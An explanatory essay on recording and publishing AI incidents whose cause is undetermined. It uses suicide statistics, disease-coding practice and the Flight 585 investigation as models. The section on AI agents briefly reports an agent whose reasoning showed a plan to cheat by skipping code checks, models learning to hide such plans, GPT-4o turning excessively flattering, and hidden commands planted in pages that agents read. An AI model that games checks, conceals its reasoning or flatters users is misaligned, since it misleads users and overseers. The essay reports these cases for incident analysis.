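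"Misuse accounted for 64% of incidents with a known cause" is still a true sentence. The trouble starts when someone shortens it.

Some publishers divide by all 200 cases and report 45% misuse and 25% system failure. These figures are correct as shares of the codes assigned, but they can't both be accurate estimates of causes, because the first would require that none of the 60 undetermined cases were misuse and the second that all of them were.

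### Giving the range

The editors can avoid choosing q by publishing the lowest and highest possible shares. The misuse share is 45% (90 ÷ 200) if none of the 60 undetermined cases were misuse, and 75% (150 ÷ 200) if all of them were. The same method gives a range of 25% to 55% for system failure. The economist Charles Manski made worst-case bounds of this kind a standard tool for data with missing answers. He has long argued that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

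The width of the range always equals the undetermined share, here 30 percentage points. The choice of method hardly matters when a database leaves 3% of cases open, but when it leaves 60% open, the range may be too wide to support many conclusions, which is also useful to know.

Even a range this wide can help someone make a decision, though people usually object that ranges are useless for that. At least a quarter of the incidents were system failures, however the 60 undetermined cases turn out, so no developer can cite these records to claim that failures are rare. The range doesn't establish that most incidents were misuse, but that would be true if more than ten of the 60 were. Editors can print that threshold and let readers judge whether it was likely met.

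Using the middle of the range, 60%, as a best estimate would mean assuming that exactly half of the undetermined incidents were misuse, and nobody has a reason to think so.

A weak assumption can narrow the range. Companies have more reason to hide their own failures than misuse by others, so the editors might assume that misuse is no more common among the unsettled incidents than among the settled ones. Then q is at most 64%, and the misuse share lies between 45% and 64%. Readers who reject the assumption can use the wider range.

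Worst-case bounds cover uncertainty about the undetermined cases but not errors in the 140 settled codes. If a tenth of those codes could be wrong (nine misuse codes and five failure codes), the misuse range widens to between about 40% and 78%. The bounds also describe only the 200 incidents in the database, which excludes incidents that no journalist covered.

### Sharing the cases out

An analyst who needs one number can divide the undetermined incidents among the known causes. Proportional redistribution splits them in the same ratio as the settled ones, so about 39 of the 60 go to misuse and 21 to system failure. Misuse then accounts for 129 of the 200 incidents, or 64%. The counts now add up to 200, but the share is the same as when the editors dropped the 60, because both methods assume that the undetermined incidents have the same mix of causes as the settled ones.

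The result can change a lot if the analyst does this separately for each type of incident. Suppose the 200 break down as follows.

| Type of incident | Misuse | System failure | Undetermined | Undetermined cases reassigned to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and deepfakes | 70 | 2 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Software and AI agents | 20 | 48 | 52 | 15.3 |
| All | 90 | 50 | 60 | 23.1 |

Misuse now has about 113 incidents, or 57%. This is lower because most unsettled incidents involve software, where failures are more common. The finer split is more believable, but it still depends on settled and unsettled incidents of the same type having the same mix of causes.

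Health researchers do this on a very large scale for the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths and illness by cause around the world. *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* (Naghavi, Makela and colleagues, 2010) covers 743 million deaths from 145 countries and uses the term "garbage code" for any code that does not give a useful underlying cause. One example is heart failure, which is usually a step on the way to death rather than its underlying cause. Injuries of undetermined intent are also on the list. That code may be the most accurate one a certifier could write, even though it doesn't help someone ranking causes of death.

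Naghavi and colleagues first identified the garbage codes. For each code, they listed the possible target causes and decided what fraction of the deaths to assign to each, separately by age and sex. They split the deaths proportionally where a code carried little information. For heart failure, they fitted a statistical model using age, sex and the country's level of development. For many other codes, they relied on published studies and expert groups.

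Redistribution raised the number of deaths from maternal causes by 40% on average across the data. It also moved 49 of 83 countries by five or more places in Naghavi and colleagues' ranking of 2005 death rates from ischaemic heart disease. In Bulgaria, the data seemed to show a slow decline in deaths from transport injuries before redistribution, but showed a rise after it.

The later paper *Public health utility of cause of death data* describes the methods the study has used since its 2019 round. The researchers now also use the other conditions listed on a death certificate, which can point to the underlying cause, and they still use proportional redistribution as one of several methods.

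### Objections to redistribution

The main difficulty is that hardly anyone can check the result. A proper test would need deaths that a certifier gave a garbage code even though their true cause is known. Naghavi and colleagues concede that such deaths are rare, because people who had an autopsy or detailed medical records seldom receive a garbage code. They do compare their maternal figures with separate audits of maternal deaths, which found true counts at 0.9 to 2.0 times the recorded ones. Their average of 1.4 falls inside that range, but so does 1.0, which would mean no correction.

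They also chose some of the fractions partly by checking whether the resulting trends stayed smooth when countries moved to a new edition of the disease classification. This is sensible, since the real trend for a disease rarely jumps in the year the codes change. But it means that a smooth trend is weak evidence that the fractions are right, and that the method could hide a real jump in such a year.

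Different models can also give very different answers. *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data* compares two models for reassigning deaths coded as heart failure. The earlier model reassigned all such deaths among men aged 50 and over in developed countries to ischaemic heart disease, while the newer one, which uses the contributing causes on each certificate, reassigned just 25%. A reader who saw only one of the resulting death rates would not know that the other was possible. In 2010, Naghavi and colleagues had not yet included this uncertainty in their adjusted rates, and listed it as future work.

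Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the redistribution. *Estimating cause-specific mortality in Madagascar* compares the capital's death records with the Global Burden of Disease estimates. Most of the code behind those estimates was public, but as far as the researchers knew, the full list of target causes was not. They also found it hard to run the redistribution step on its own, so they used a simplified version.

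Analysts can also leave most of the vague codes alone. *Mortality trends for ischemic heart disease in China* did so because most of those codes had small and stable shares. The exception was chronic pulmonary heart disease, which accounted for 6.4% of deaths. The paper counted those deaths as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease because earlier research had found that 96% of Chinese cases of chronic pulmonary heart disease developed from it. Editors of incident databases should likewise reassign a group of undetermined cases only when they have outside evidence about where those cases belong.

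Editors can sometimes gather that evidence themselves. Suppose they draw 20 of the 60 undetermined incidents at random, investigate them as thoroughly as they can, and settle every one. If eight turn out to be misuse, the estimate of q is 40% and the estimated overall misuse share is 57%. With only 20 cases, q could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so the overall share lies between roughly 51% and 63%. This narrows the range from 30 points to 12 without a model. If some of the 20 cannot be settled, the editors have to widen the range to allow for them.

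### Counting suicide and undetermined intent together

The ONS uses a much simpler method for suicide. It counts every death of undetermined intent at age 15 or over as a suicide, which sets q at 100% for that age group. Its current definition also includes intentional self-harm deaths from age 10. On that definition, it counted 6,162 suicides registered in England and Wales in 2025.

The Department of Health's *Statistical update on suicide* gives the official reason for including open verdicts in suicide totals. Research had shown that most of them were probably suicides that could not be proved to the high legal standard coroners had to apply.

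Including undetermined deaths in the total counts some accidents as suicides. ONS's *Suicides in England and Wales* (2025) gives a total of 6,190 for 2024. About 11% of those deaths, or roughly 680, were of undetermined intent. If a quarter of the 680 were accidents, as the Swedish reviews mentioned earlier suggest, the total is too high by about 170 deaths, or just under 3%. In 2001, when 31% of the deaths in the total were of undetermined intent, the same proportion of accidents would have made the total nearly 8% too high. The method works well when the undetermined group is small or when nearly all of its cases belong in the same category.

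The lower standard of proof has weakened the official reason for including open verdicts in suicide totals. Before 2018, a coroner who thought suicide 80% likely could still have had to return an open verdict, so it was reasonable to assume that most open verdicts were suicides. A coroner now needs only to find suicide more likely than not, so in principle a death stays open only when the coroner did not find that. Coroners may not apply the rule so strictly, and ONS found that they adjusted to it gradually. But the older research describes deaths judged under the higher standard, and someone should repeat it on recent ones.

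Until January 2016, the definition left out children under 15. When ONS added intentional self-harm at ages 10 to 14, it applied the new definition to every year back to 1981, so the change did not cause a jump in the series.

An AI incident database should not copy the method, because no research shows that undetermined incidents are mostly misuse or mostly system failures. Counting all 60 as misuse puts misuse at 75% of incidents, and counting all 60 as system failures puts failures at 55%. A regulator might still want the second figure as a precaution, to see how many cases deserve a closer look. The chart should then label the 110 incidents as "failures and possible failures".

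### When only the coding changes

The 200 incidents so far come from a single year. Suppose the next year brings 200 more with the same mix of true causes, 114 misuse and 86 system failures, but the editors have since lowered the evidence threshold. The coders now settle 40 of the 60 incidents they would previously have left undetermined.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coded misuse | 90 | 106 |
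| Coded system failure | 50 | 74 |
| Undetermined | 60 | 20 |
| System failures as a share of all incidents | 25% | 37% |
| System failures as a share of settled incidents | 36% | 41% |
| Range for the system failure share | 25–55% | 37–47% |
| True share of system failures | 43% | 43% |

A bar chart of system failures shows a rise of 48%, although the only change was that coders became more willing to decide. Dropping the undetermined cases makes the false rise smaller but doesn't remove it, and proportional redistribution gives the same shares as dropping them. The ranges are the only published figures in the table that don't mislead. The second range lies entirely inside the first, so a careful reader would conclude that the share may not have changed.

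The error can also go in the opposite direction. If companies become more secretive and coders can classify only 100 of the second 200 cases, 70 as misuse and 30 as system failures, recorded system failures fall by 40%, which an industry body could present as progress.

Part of the recorded fall in SIDS after 1999 was a shift of this kind. England's suicide figures show how much a combined count can help. ONS gives these rates per 100,000 people for deaths registered in England and Wales.

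| | 2017 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional self-harm | 7.7 | 10.1 | +31% |
| Undetermined intent | 1.8 | 1.3 | −28% |
| Both together | 9.5 | 11.4 | +20% |

The first row alone shows recorded suicides rising by nearly a third. Adding the two rows removes the part of that rise that came from coroners leaving fewer deaths open. The combined total still rose by 20%, which is harder to interpret. ONS thinks the lower standard of proof probably raised this total too, but Scotland, which did not change its standard, also recorded more probable suicides in 2018 and 2019.

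A change in coding rules can still add deaths to a combined count from a category outside it. In 2011 the ONS adopted new international coding rules that moved some deaths from mental and behavioural disorders to self-poisoning of undetermined intent. Those deaths entered the suicide figures although nobody had reassessed the individual cases.

The best remedy for a changed rule is to code some of the same cases under both versions. If the editors recode the first year's 200 incidents with the lower threshold, they will get about 106, 74 and 20, and the apparent rise disappears. National statistics offices have occasionally done this when the disease classification changed, but it is expensive with human coders. Editors who use a language model can recode the whole database in an afternoon, so they have little reason not to.

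If recoding is impossible, the editors should mark the change on the chart. After Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, raised concerns about how people were reading the rise in suicide rates, the ONS decided to add a vertical line and a footnote at July 2018 on its main suicide charts, and to mention the change whenever it compares earlier and later figures.

### "About half" of AI incidents were intentional

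MIT's AI Incident Tracker publishes the best-known totals of this kind. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, says about half of all reported incidents "were tagged as intentionally caused". This wording is more careful than most because "reported" and "tagged" show that the figure counts codes assigned to a selected set of stories. In a note under the charts, the Initiative adds that voluntary reporting biases the sample, some classifications will be wrong, and readers should treat patterns as indicative.

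The sentence still omits the most important number here, the count of incidents whose intent nobody could establish. Users can set the pie chart to show intent, but it can't show that number either, because those incidents can only be coded under the catch-all "other".

Of the 988 incidents discussed earlier, 416 were coded intentional and 12 "other", so the worst-case range for the intentional share runs from 42.1% to 43.3%. The range is narrow because the coder could hardly ever express doubt. Such bounds are reliable only if the undetermined count is accurate.

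Suppose instead that a model with an "undetermined" option had coded the 1,600 incidents the tracker now covers and found 720 intentional, 640 unintentional and 240 undetermined. The intentional share would then be between 45% and 60%. "About half" would be a fair summary, but readers would know that "most" might also be true.

The intentional share was 42% among 988 incidents and is about half among 1,600. If both figures are right, around 60% of the added incidents were intentional. That is plausible, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents involving video, voice and image generators have increased dramatically since 2022 and now make up around half of the total. Deepfakes and scams are seldom accidental. The initiative also reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

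Some of the rise could still come from a change in the coder. According to the AI Incident Database, in April 2025 the tool sent each incident to "the latest version" of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so a new release would change the coder even if nobody edited the instructions. Readers would need to know whether the same version of the model, with the same instructions, coded every year on the chart. If it did, a change of coder can't explain the rise.

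The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has also changed, growing from ten types of harm to 13. The additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. One of the tracker's ready-made charts gives each incident its highest rating in any category. Adding a category can raise that rating but not lower it, so the number of severe incidents can grow even if nobody reports a new one. The scale's "negligible" rating also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so readers can't tell little harm from no information.

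MIT's statements about the tool's accuracy do not quite agree. In the notes under its charts, MIT describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two human experts, and promises an article. *How is AI harming us?*, the front page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. The ten-incident test described earlier is too small to settle how accurate the tool is, but it showed how much the codes for the EU AI Act's risk levels depend on the wording of the instructions. A published finding that 5% of incidents fall in the Act's "unacceptable" category and 26% in its "high-risk" category therefore needs a note on which instructions produced it.

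One sentence beside the chart could supply most of the missing information by giving the intentional, unintentional and undetermined counts, the model and instructions that produced them, and the date.

### The least a chart should state

A chart of incident causes needs to appear alongside the undetermined count, the range, the version of the coding rules and the date of the data.

The chart should show the undetermined count as its own bar or slice, in the same units as the others, and not only in a footnote, because people copy charts without their footnotes. If the database also uses "not reported" and "pending", the chart can group the three to save space, provided the editors publish the separate counts somewhere. A reader who sees 60 undetermined incidents next to 50 system failures will understand that the ranking of causes is not settled.

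The range should come before any single estimate. Editors who also publish an estimate should briefly say how they treated the undetermined cases, for example "assuming the same mix of causes within each type of incident". When there is room for only one figure, "at least 45% were misuse" is about as short as "64% were misuse" and doesn't depend on an assumption.

The version of the coding rules should identify the taxonomy, the evidence threshold and, for automated coding, the model and its instructions. If the rules changed during the period a chart covers, the chart should mark the change.

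The date matters because a year's total can change depending on when it is counted. By the end of 2024, the ONS knew of 5,418 suicides in 2023, and three months later it knew of 5,570. The ONS now compares years by counting only the deaths registered within 18 months of the end of each year. Without that limit, the latest year nearly always looks like an improvement. Counting by date of registration instead of date of death can even reverse a trend. In Wales, the suicide rate rose from 13.9 to 15.7 per 100,000 between 2023 and 2024 by date of registration, but fell from 13.9 to 11.8 by date of death.

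AI incident counts change for similar reasons. Editors add old incidents late, and the newest incidents will tend to have the most undetermined codes because there has been the least time for court filings or investigations. Editors also merge duplicate names in the registry of companies and systems. Atherton and McGregor warn that a merge can change a company's total "without any new external incident occurring", and they advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

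For the 200 incidents, a caption that meets all four requirements could read as follows:

> Of 200 AI incidents, 90 were coded as misuse, 50 as system failure and 60 as undetermined. Depending on the causes of the undetermined cases, misuse accounts for 45–75% of incidents and system failure for 25–55%. The coding follows version 3 of the rules, which requires a probability of at least 70% to assign a cause. The data are as of 1 December 2026.

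## Reopening undetermined cases when new evidence arrives

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, was lining up to land at Colorado Springs when it rolled right, pitched nose-down and hit the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could not establish a cause after 21 months and published its findings in December 1992 as *Uncontrolled Collision With Terrain for Undetermined Reasons*. In 2001 it amended those findings to name a fault in the rudder system as the cause.

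### Two explanations for one crash

The investigators thought the most likely explanations were a malfunction in the flight controls and a rotor, a horizontal vortex of air that forms when strong wind crosses mountains. Conditions that morning favoured rotors. One witness had seen rotor clouds nearby 10 to 15 minutes before the crash, and another estimated a gust at 90 miles per hour. But the rotor would have had to be ten times worse than any previously documented. Nobody near the site reported the roar that intense rotors usually make, and the flight data recorder did not show the jump in altitude readings that a strong vortex should cause.

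The aircraft also had a history of rudder trouble. Crews had felt it swing right without any command six and four days before the crash. Investigators found a loose wire and a damaged bearing in the rudder system, but their simulations showed that pilots could easily have countered the movements these faults might cause. They acknowledged that they might have missed another control fault.

On balance, the Flight 585 investigators considered a severe rotor more likely, so a best-guess code would have been "weather". The NTSB left the cause open because too little was known about rotors. In June 2001 it counted only four crashes of transport aircraft in its 34-year history, including Flight 585, whose cause it had been unable to determine.

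In September 1994 another 737, USAir Flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. In June 1996 the crew of a third 737, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, regained control after a similar upset and could describe what had happened. Investigators then tested the hydraulic valve that moves the rudder and found that one of its two sliding parts could jam without leaving a mark. The other part could then travel too far and push the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command.

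In *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), the amended report on Flight 585, the NTSB named this rudder reversal as the most likely cause and called a rotor "very unlikely". The finding is still a probability, because the tests produced the jam only at temperatures that airliners would not normally meet, and the valve from Flight 585 was too badly damaged to measure accurately. The board changed its mind because of evidence from two other aircraft and from the laboratory.

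### What a guess would have cost

If the board had recorded a rotor as the cause in 1992, Flight 585 would have counted as a weather accident, and the USAir investigators would have had less reason to compare the two crashes. They might well have compared them anyway, so nobody can say how much the guess would have delayed them. If the board had guessed "rudder," it would have named the right system but probably the wrong defect, because investigators had not identified the jam. Airlines could then have replaced the damaged bearing and kept flying with the dangerous valve. More than 3,000 of these aircraft were in use by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*.

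In 1992, without having determined a cause, the board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require tests and design changes for the rudder valve, and to study the winds around Colorado Springs. The wind research later helped to rule out a rotor as the cause. Boeing had argued in 1997 that a rotor could explain the crash if it strengthened as it neared the ground, but researchers had never documented one that did. Boeing's rotor would also have had to spin about 36 times as fast as the strongest on record in the area.

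Leaving the finding open did not prevent the USAir crash. The 1992 recommendations addressed a different way the valve could fail, and investigators identified the jam only after that crash had killed 132 more people.

The 1992 report also specified which data were missing. The aircraft's recorder stored only five kinds of data, and the investigators wrote that readings of the rudder and other control surfaces would have shown, with a high level of confidence, whether an outside force such as a rotor was acting on the plane. When airlines asked to be excused from a rule requiring better recorders, the board cited Flight 585 in its objection. An AI incident database that records which log was missing from each undetermined case could help regulators argue for logging rules in the same way.

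### Amending a death certificate

American death certifiers assume that any case may change. Hanzlick and colleagues write that cases are "seldom, if ever, truly" closed, because a certifier reaches a conclusion while the investigation is still going on. The certifier can amend the manner of death at any time if relevant and material information turns up, normally through the state office that keeps death records. The new information can be a fact about the person who died, such as a note found in a drawer, or a development in medicine or forensic science, such as the valve tests.

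Unlike new information, the change of approach mentioned earlier does not oblige a certifier to amend old certificates. AI incident databases should also distinguish the two. If editors lower their threshold and recode 40 records, they have learned nothing new about those incidents, so they should log the reason in each record's history as "new rule", not "new evidence".

Certifiers do not always amend death certificates when they can, as Maryland's restraint deaths show. The auditors there had reread existing files, and an office can easily decide that a second opinion is not new information. An AI database could avoid this by letting someone other than the original coder decide whether to reopen a record.

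### When reporting on an AI incident is reversed

In the AI Incident Database, later news about an event normally goes into the existing record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach a new report if it adds material facts, and to rewrite the description only if the new facts change the essential event, the harm or the part AI played. Editors must not treat a settlement or an apology as proof of every allegation. They should also keep the chronology intact, so that a later verdict does not make the risk look obvious from the start.

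The rules are stricter when new reporting undermines the record's main premise. Atherton and McGregor give two examples, a forged forensic report and a disputed finding that a video is a deepfake. Editors should then stop adding the material or revise the record to show the uncertainty. They must not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If nothing still supports AI involvement, they may have to reclassify or remove the record.

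Suppose a recording circulates of a mayor insulting voters. The mayor calls it fake, a laboratory report supports the claim, and editors file a deepfake incident. A journalist later shows that the report was forged. The editors have lost their best evidence that AI made the recording, though the forgery doesn't show that the recording is real. They should change the code for AI involvement to "undetermined" and revise the title to say that the mayor claims the recording is fake. If the original file then surfaces and shows that the recording is genuine, the record no longer belongs among the incidents.

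Removing a record at the first of these stages would treat an unsettled case as settled. Even at the second stage, a deleted page leaves researchers wondering why an incident in their older download is missing from the website. When editors merge duplicate records, the database already keeps the retired number and redirects it to the surviving one. It could similarly keep a short page for each withdrawn incident, giving the number, the date and the reason.

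The guide asks editors to correct errors transparently, but it makes dated notes on later developments optional. The NTSB documented its changes much more clearly. It opened the amended Flight 585 report by explaining why it had reopened the case, and it marked new or revised text with a bar in the margin. Its report on the USAir crash, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), begins with a dated list of corrections, including one for two figures printed in the wrong order.

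### Totals already in print

A reopened case changes a total that someone may already have quoted. In the earlier example of 200 incidents, editors published totals of 90 cases of misuse, 50 system failures and 60 undetermined cases. Suppose they later use court documents to reclassify 12 of the 60, four as misuse and eight as system failures.

| | First published | After 12 cases are settled |
|---|---|---|
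| Misuse | 90 | 94 |
| System failure | 50 | 58 |
| Undetermined | 60 | 48 |
| Range for misuse | 45–75% | 47–71% |
| Range for system failure | 25–55% | 29–53% |

Both new ranges fall inside the old ones, as they always do when the only change is that undetermined cases get a cause, so editors who published ranges have nothing to retract. A single published figure can become outdated, as misuse's share of settled cases did when it fell from 64% to 62%. Amending a settled code can push a total outside its published range, which is a reason to report such amendments separately.

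A revised cause counts in the year the incident happened. Investigators reclassified Flight 585 as a rudder accident in 2001, but it belongs in the 1991 total for rudder accidents. Editors should keep the old table available with its date and publish the revised table beside it, stating how many codes changed and why, so that readers don't mistake the revision for a trend.

### What an undetermined record should hold

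An editor who reopens a case may be a different person from the coder who left it open, and may be working years later. The record should therefore contain:

- **The rival explanations**, including "something else". The NTSB's later finding came from the possibility, acknowledged in 1992, that a fault had gone undetected.
- **The evidence for and against each one**, with its source. Boeing's review of probable cause, which the FAA (2022) hosts, has a table like this, in which each scenario appears with its supporting evidence and a verdict on whether it remains a candidate.
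- **The fact that would decide between them**, described precisely enough for someone to request it. "More information from the company" is too vague.
- **Who holds that fact**, and when they are likely to delete it. If nobody holds it, as with Flight 585's rudder readings, the record should state this, because then only a similar incident or a new test can help.
- **A review date**, set before any deletion date.

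The record also needs a history of its codes, with the date and reason for each change. Paeth and colleagues point out that the GMF labels "known" and "potential" let editors upgrade or downgrade an annotation later. A "potential" label with its reasoning attached is much easier to revise than a code with no explanation.

### Evidence from AI agents

The fact that would decide a case is harder to name when the case involves an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a payment account or a command line. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups, all of which can be involved in one incident. System factors come from development, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a badly worded request or a web page with hidden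 commands. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to observe, understand, decide or act.

To test these possibilities, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools. Public reports rarely contain any of this. Some of it, such as browsing history, is private, so Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer or deployer should include in an incident report from what it should keep and give to investigators on request. The table lists their categories as requests that an editor could write into a record.

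| Rival explanation | Evidence that would show it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used the wrong tool, or gave the right one wrong instructions | Log of each tool call, with its contents and the reply | Deployer |
| The tool malfunctioned | The tool's own log of the request and the action it took | Tool provider |
| A user ordered the harmful action | The prompt, and the account that sent it | Deployer |
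| Someone hid commands in material the agent read | The text of the pages or emails the agent opened | Deployer |
| The software around the model hid an error from it | The tool's reply beside the text the model received | Deployer |
| The developer had recently changed the system | The model version and standing instructions on that day | Developer |

The details of tool use matter because several failures look the same from outside. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes between a malfunctioning tool, the wrong choice of tool, wrong inputs and steps taken in the wrong order. It also notes that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from an authorised user. In any of these cases, the public may learn only that an agent deleted some files.

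*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that both the deployer and the tool provider could keep logs. If one company refuses to share its logs, an editor could ask the other. This would not have helped with the Cost Explorer outage, because Amazon made the agent, deployed it and ran the service it changed.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal their intentions. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also cite evidence that models can learn to hide such plans if developers penalise them for writing the plans down. Incriminating reasoning is therefore good evidence against an agent, but harmless reasoning is only weak evidence that it did nothing wrong.

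Some causes stay uncertain even with full access to the records. An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and although OpenAI had all the records, it could say only that a combination of changes "may have played a part".

### An invented example

The record below is invented, including the companies and the percentages.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | On 9 February 2026 a supplier accepted an order for 40,000 anaesthetic cartridges from a chain of dental clinics that needed 400. The clinics' AI purchasing agent had placed it. The bill used up the chain's credit, later orders failed, and clinics cancelled 31 appointments. |
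| Question | Did the agent contribute to the harm by entering the wrong quantity? |
| Code | Undetermined (rules version 3, 70% threshold) |
| Explanation A: the agent entered the wrong quantity (45%) | For: it had added a zero to an order for gloves in January. Against: its developer reports no such errors at other customers. |
| Explanation B: the supplier's software changed the quantity (30%) | For: another customer, who ordered by hand, complained of a similar error that week. Against: the supplier says it found no fault, but has not released its log. |
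| Explanation C: an employee typed 40,000 (20%) | For: she typed the request by hand at closing time. Against: she remembers typing 400. |
| Something else | 5% |
| Ruled out | A packing mistake, because the invoice also shows 40,000 |
| Deciding facts | The quantity in the request that reached the supplier, and the quantity in the employee's prompt |
| Holders | The supplier has the request. The dental chain has the prompt and deletes its agent logs after 180 days, on 8 August 2026. |
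| Review date | 1 June 2026 |
| Reopen sooner if | The same agent or the same supplier's software appears in a new incident |
| History | 2 March 2026: first coded, undetermined |

Suppose the supplier releases its log in May, and the log shows that a request for 40,000 arrived. That rules out explanation B. If the remaining explanations fit the log equally well, the agent's probability rises to 45 ÷ 70, or 64%, which is still below the threshold. The code stays "undetermined", but the editors now need only the prompt, and they have until August to get it. If the figure in the prompt is 400, the employee is cleared too, and the agent's probability rises to 45 ÷ 50, or 90%. The editors then enter "contributed" and add a dated line to the history without erasing the first one.

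### Choosing which cases to reopen

Volunteers who struggle to keep up with new incidents don't have time to investigate every open case afresh, but Flight 585 suggests that most reopenings can take much less work. The expensive tests were part of the USAir investigation, and apart from the changes they prompted, the NTSB described the amended report as "substantially the same" as the 1992 one. The old report already set out the evidence, so the board mainly had to reconsider what it meant.

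Editors could reopen an undetermined record only when the deciding fact surfaces, perhaps in a court filing, when a new incident involves the same system and a similar failure, as happened with the 737s, or when the record's review date arrives. On the review date, a ten-minute search is enough unless it finds something. Reviewing 60 records once a year would take ten hours. After two reviews that find nothing, editors can drop the review date and wait for one of the other two events.

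If more records qualify than the editors can handle, they can rank them by the chance that a review will settle the case, multiplied by how much the answer matters and divided by the hours needed. Suppose three records are waiting:

- A court filing probably contains the missing log for a minor billing error. The chance is 0.8, the importance 1 and the time two hours, which gives a score of 0.4.
- Three new incidents involve an agent already suspected of deleting hospital files. The chance is 0.3, the importance 5 and the time three hours, which gives 0.5.
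- A serious injury has reached its review date with no new evidence. The chance is 0.02, the importance 10 and the time three hours, which gives 0.07.

The hospital case comes first, although the billing error is more likely to be settled. The injury is the most serious of the three, but it gets only the ten-minute search because rereading the same articles for three hours would almost certainly leave it undetermined. The scores are rough and useful only for setting the order.

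Editors should not let the companies involved choose which cases to reopen. Companies explain an incident more readily when the user was at fault, so if editors rely on whatever evidence companies send, misuse will be overrepresented among the settled cases even if every amended code is correct. When a company offers a log showing that its system was not at fault in one incident, editors should also ask for the logs from its other undetermined incidents and record any refusal.
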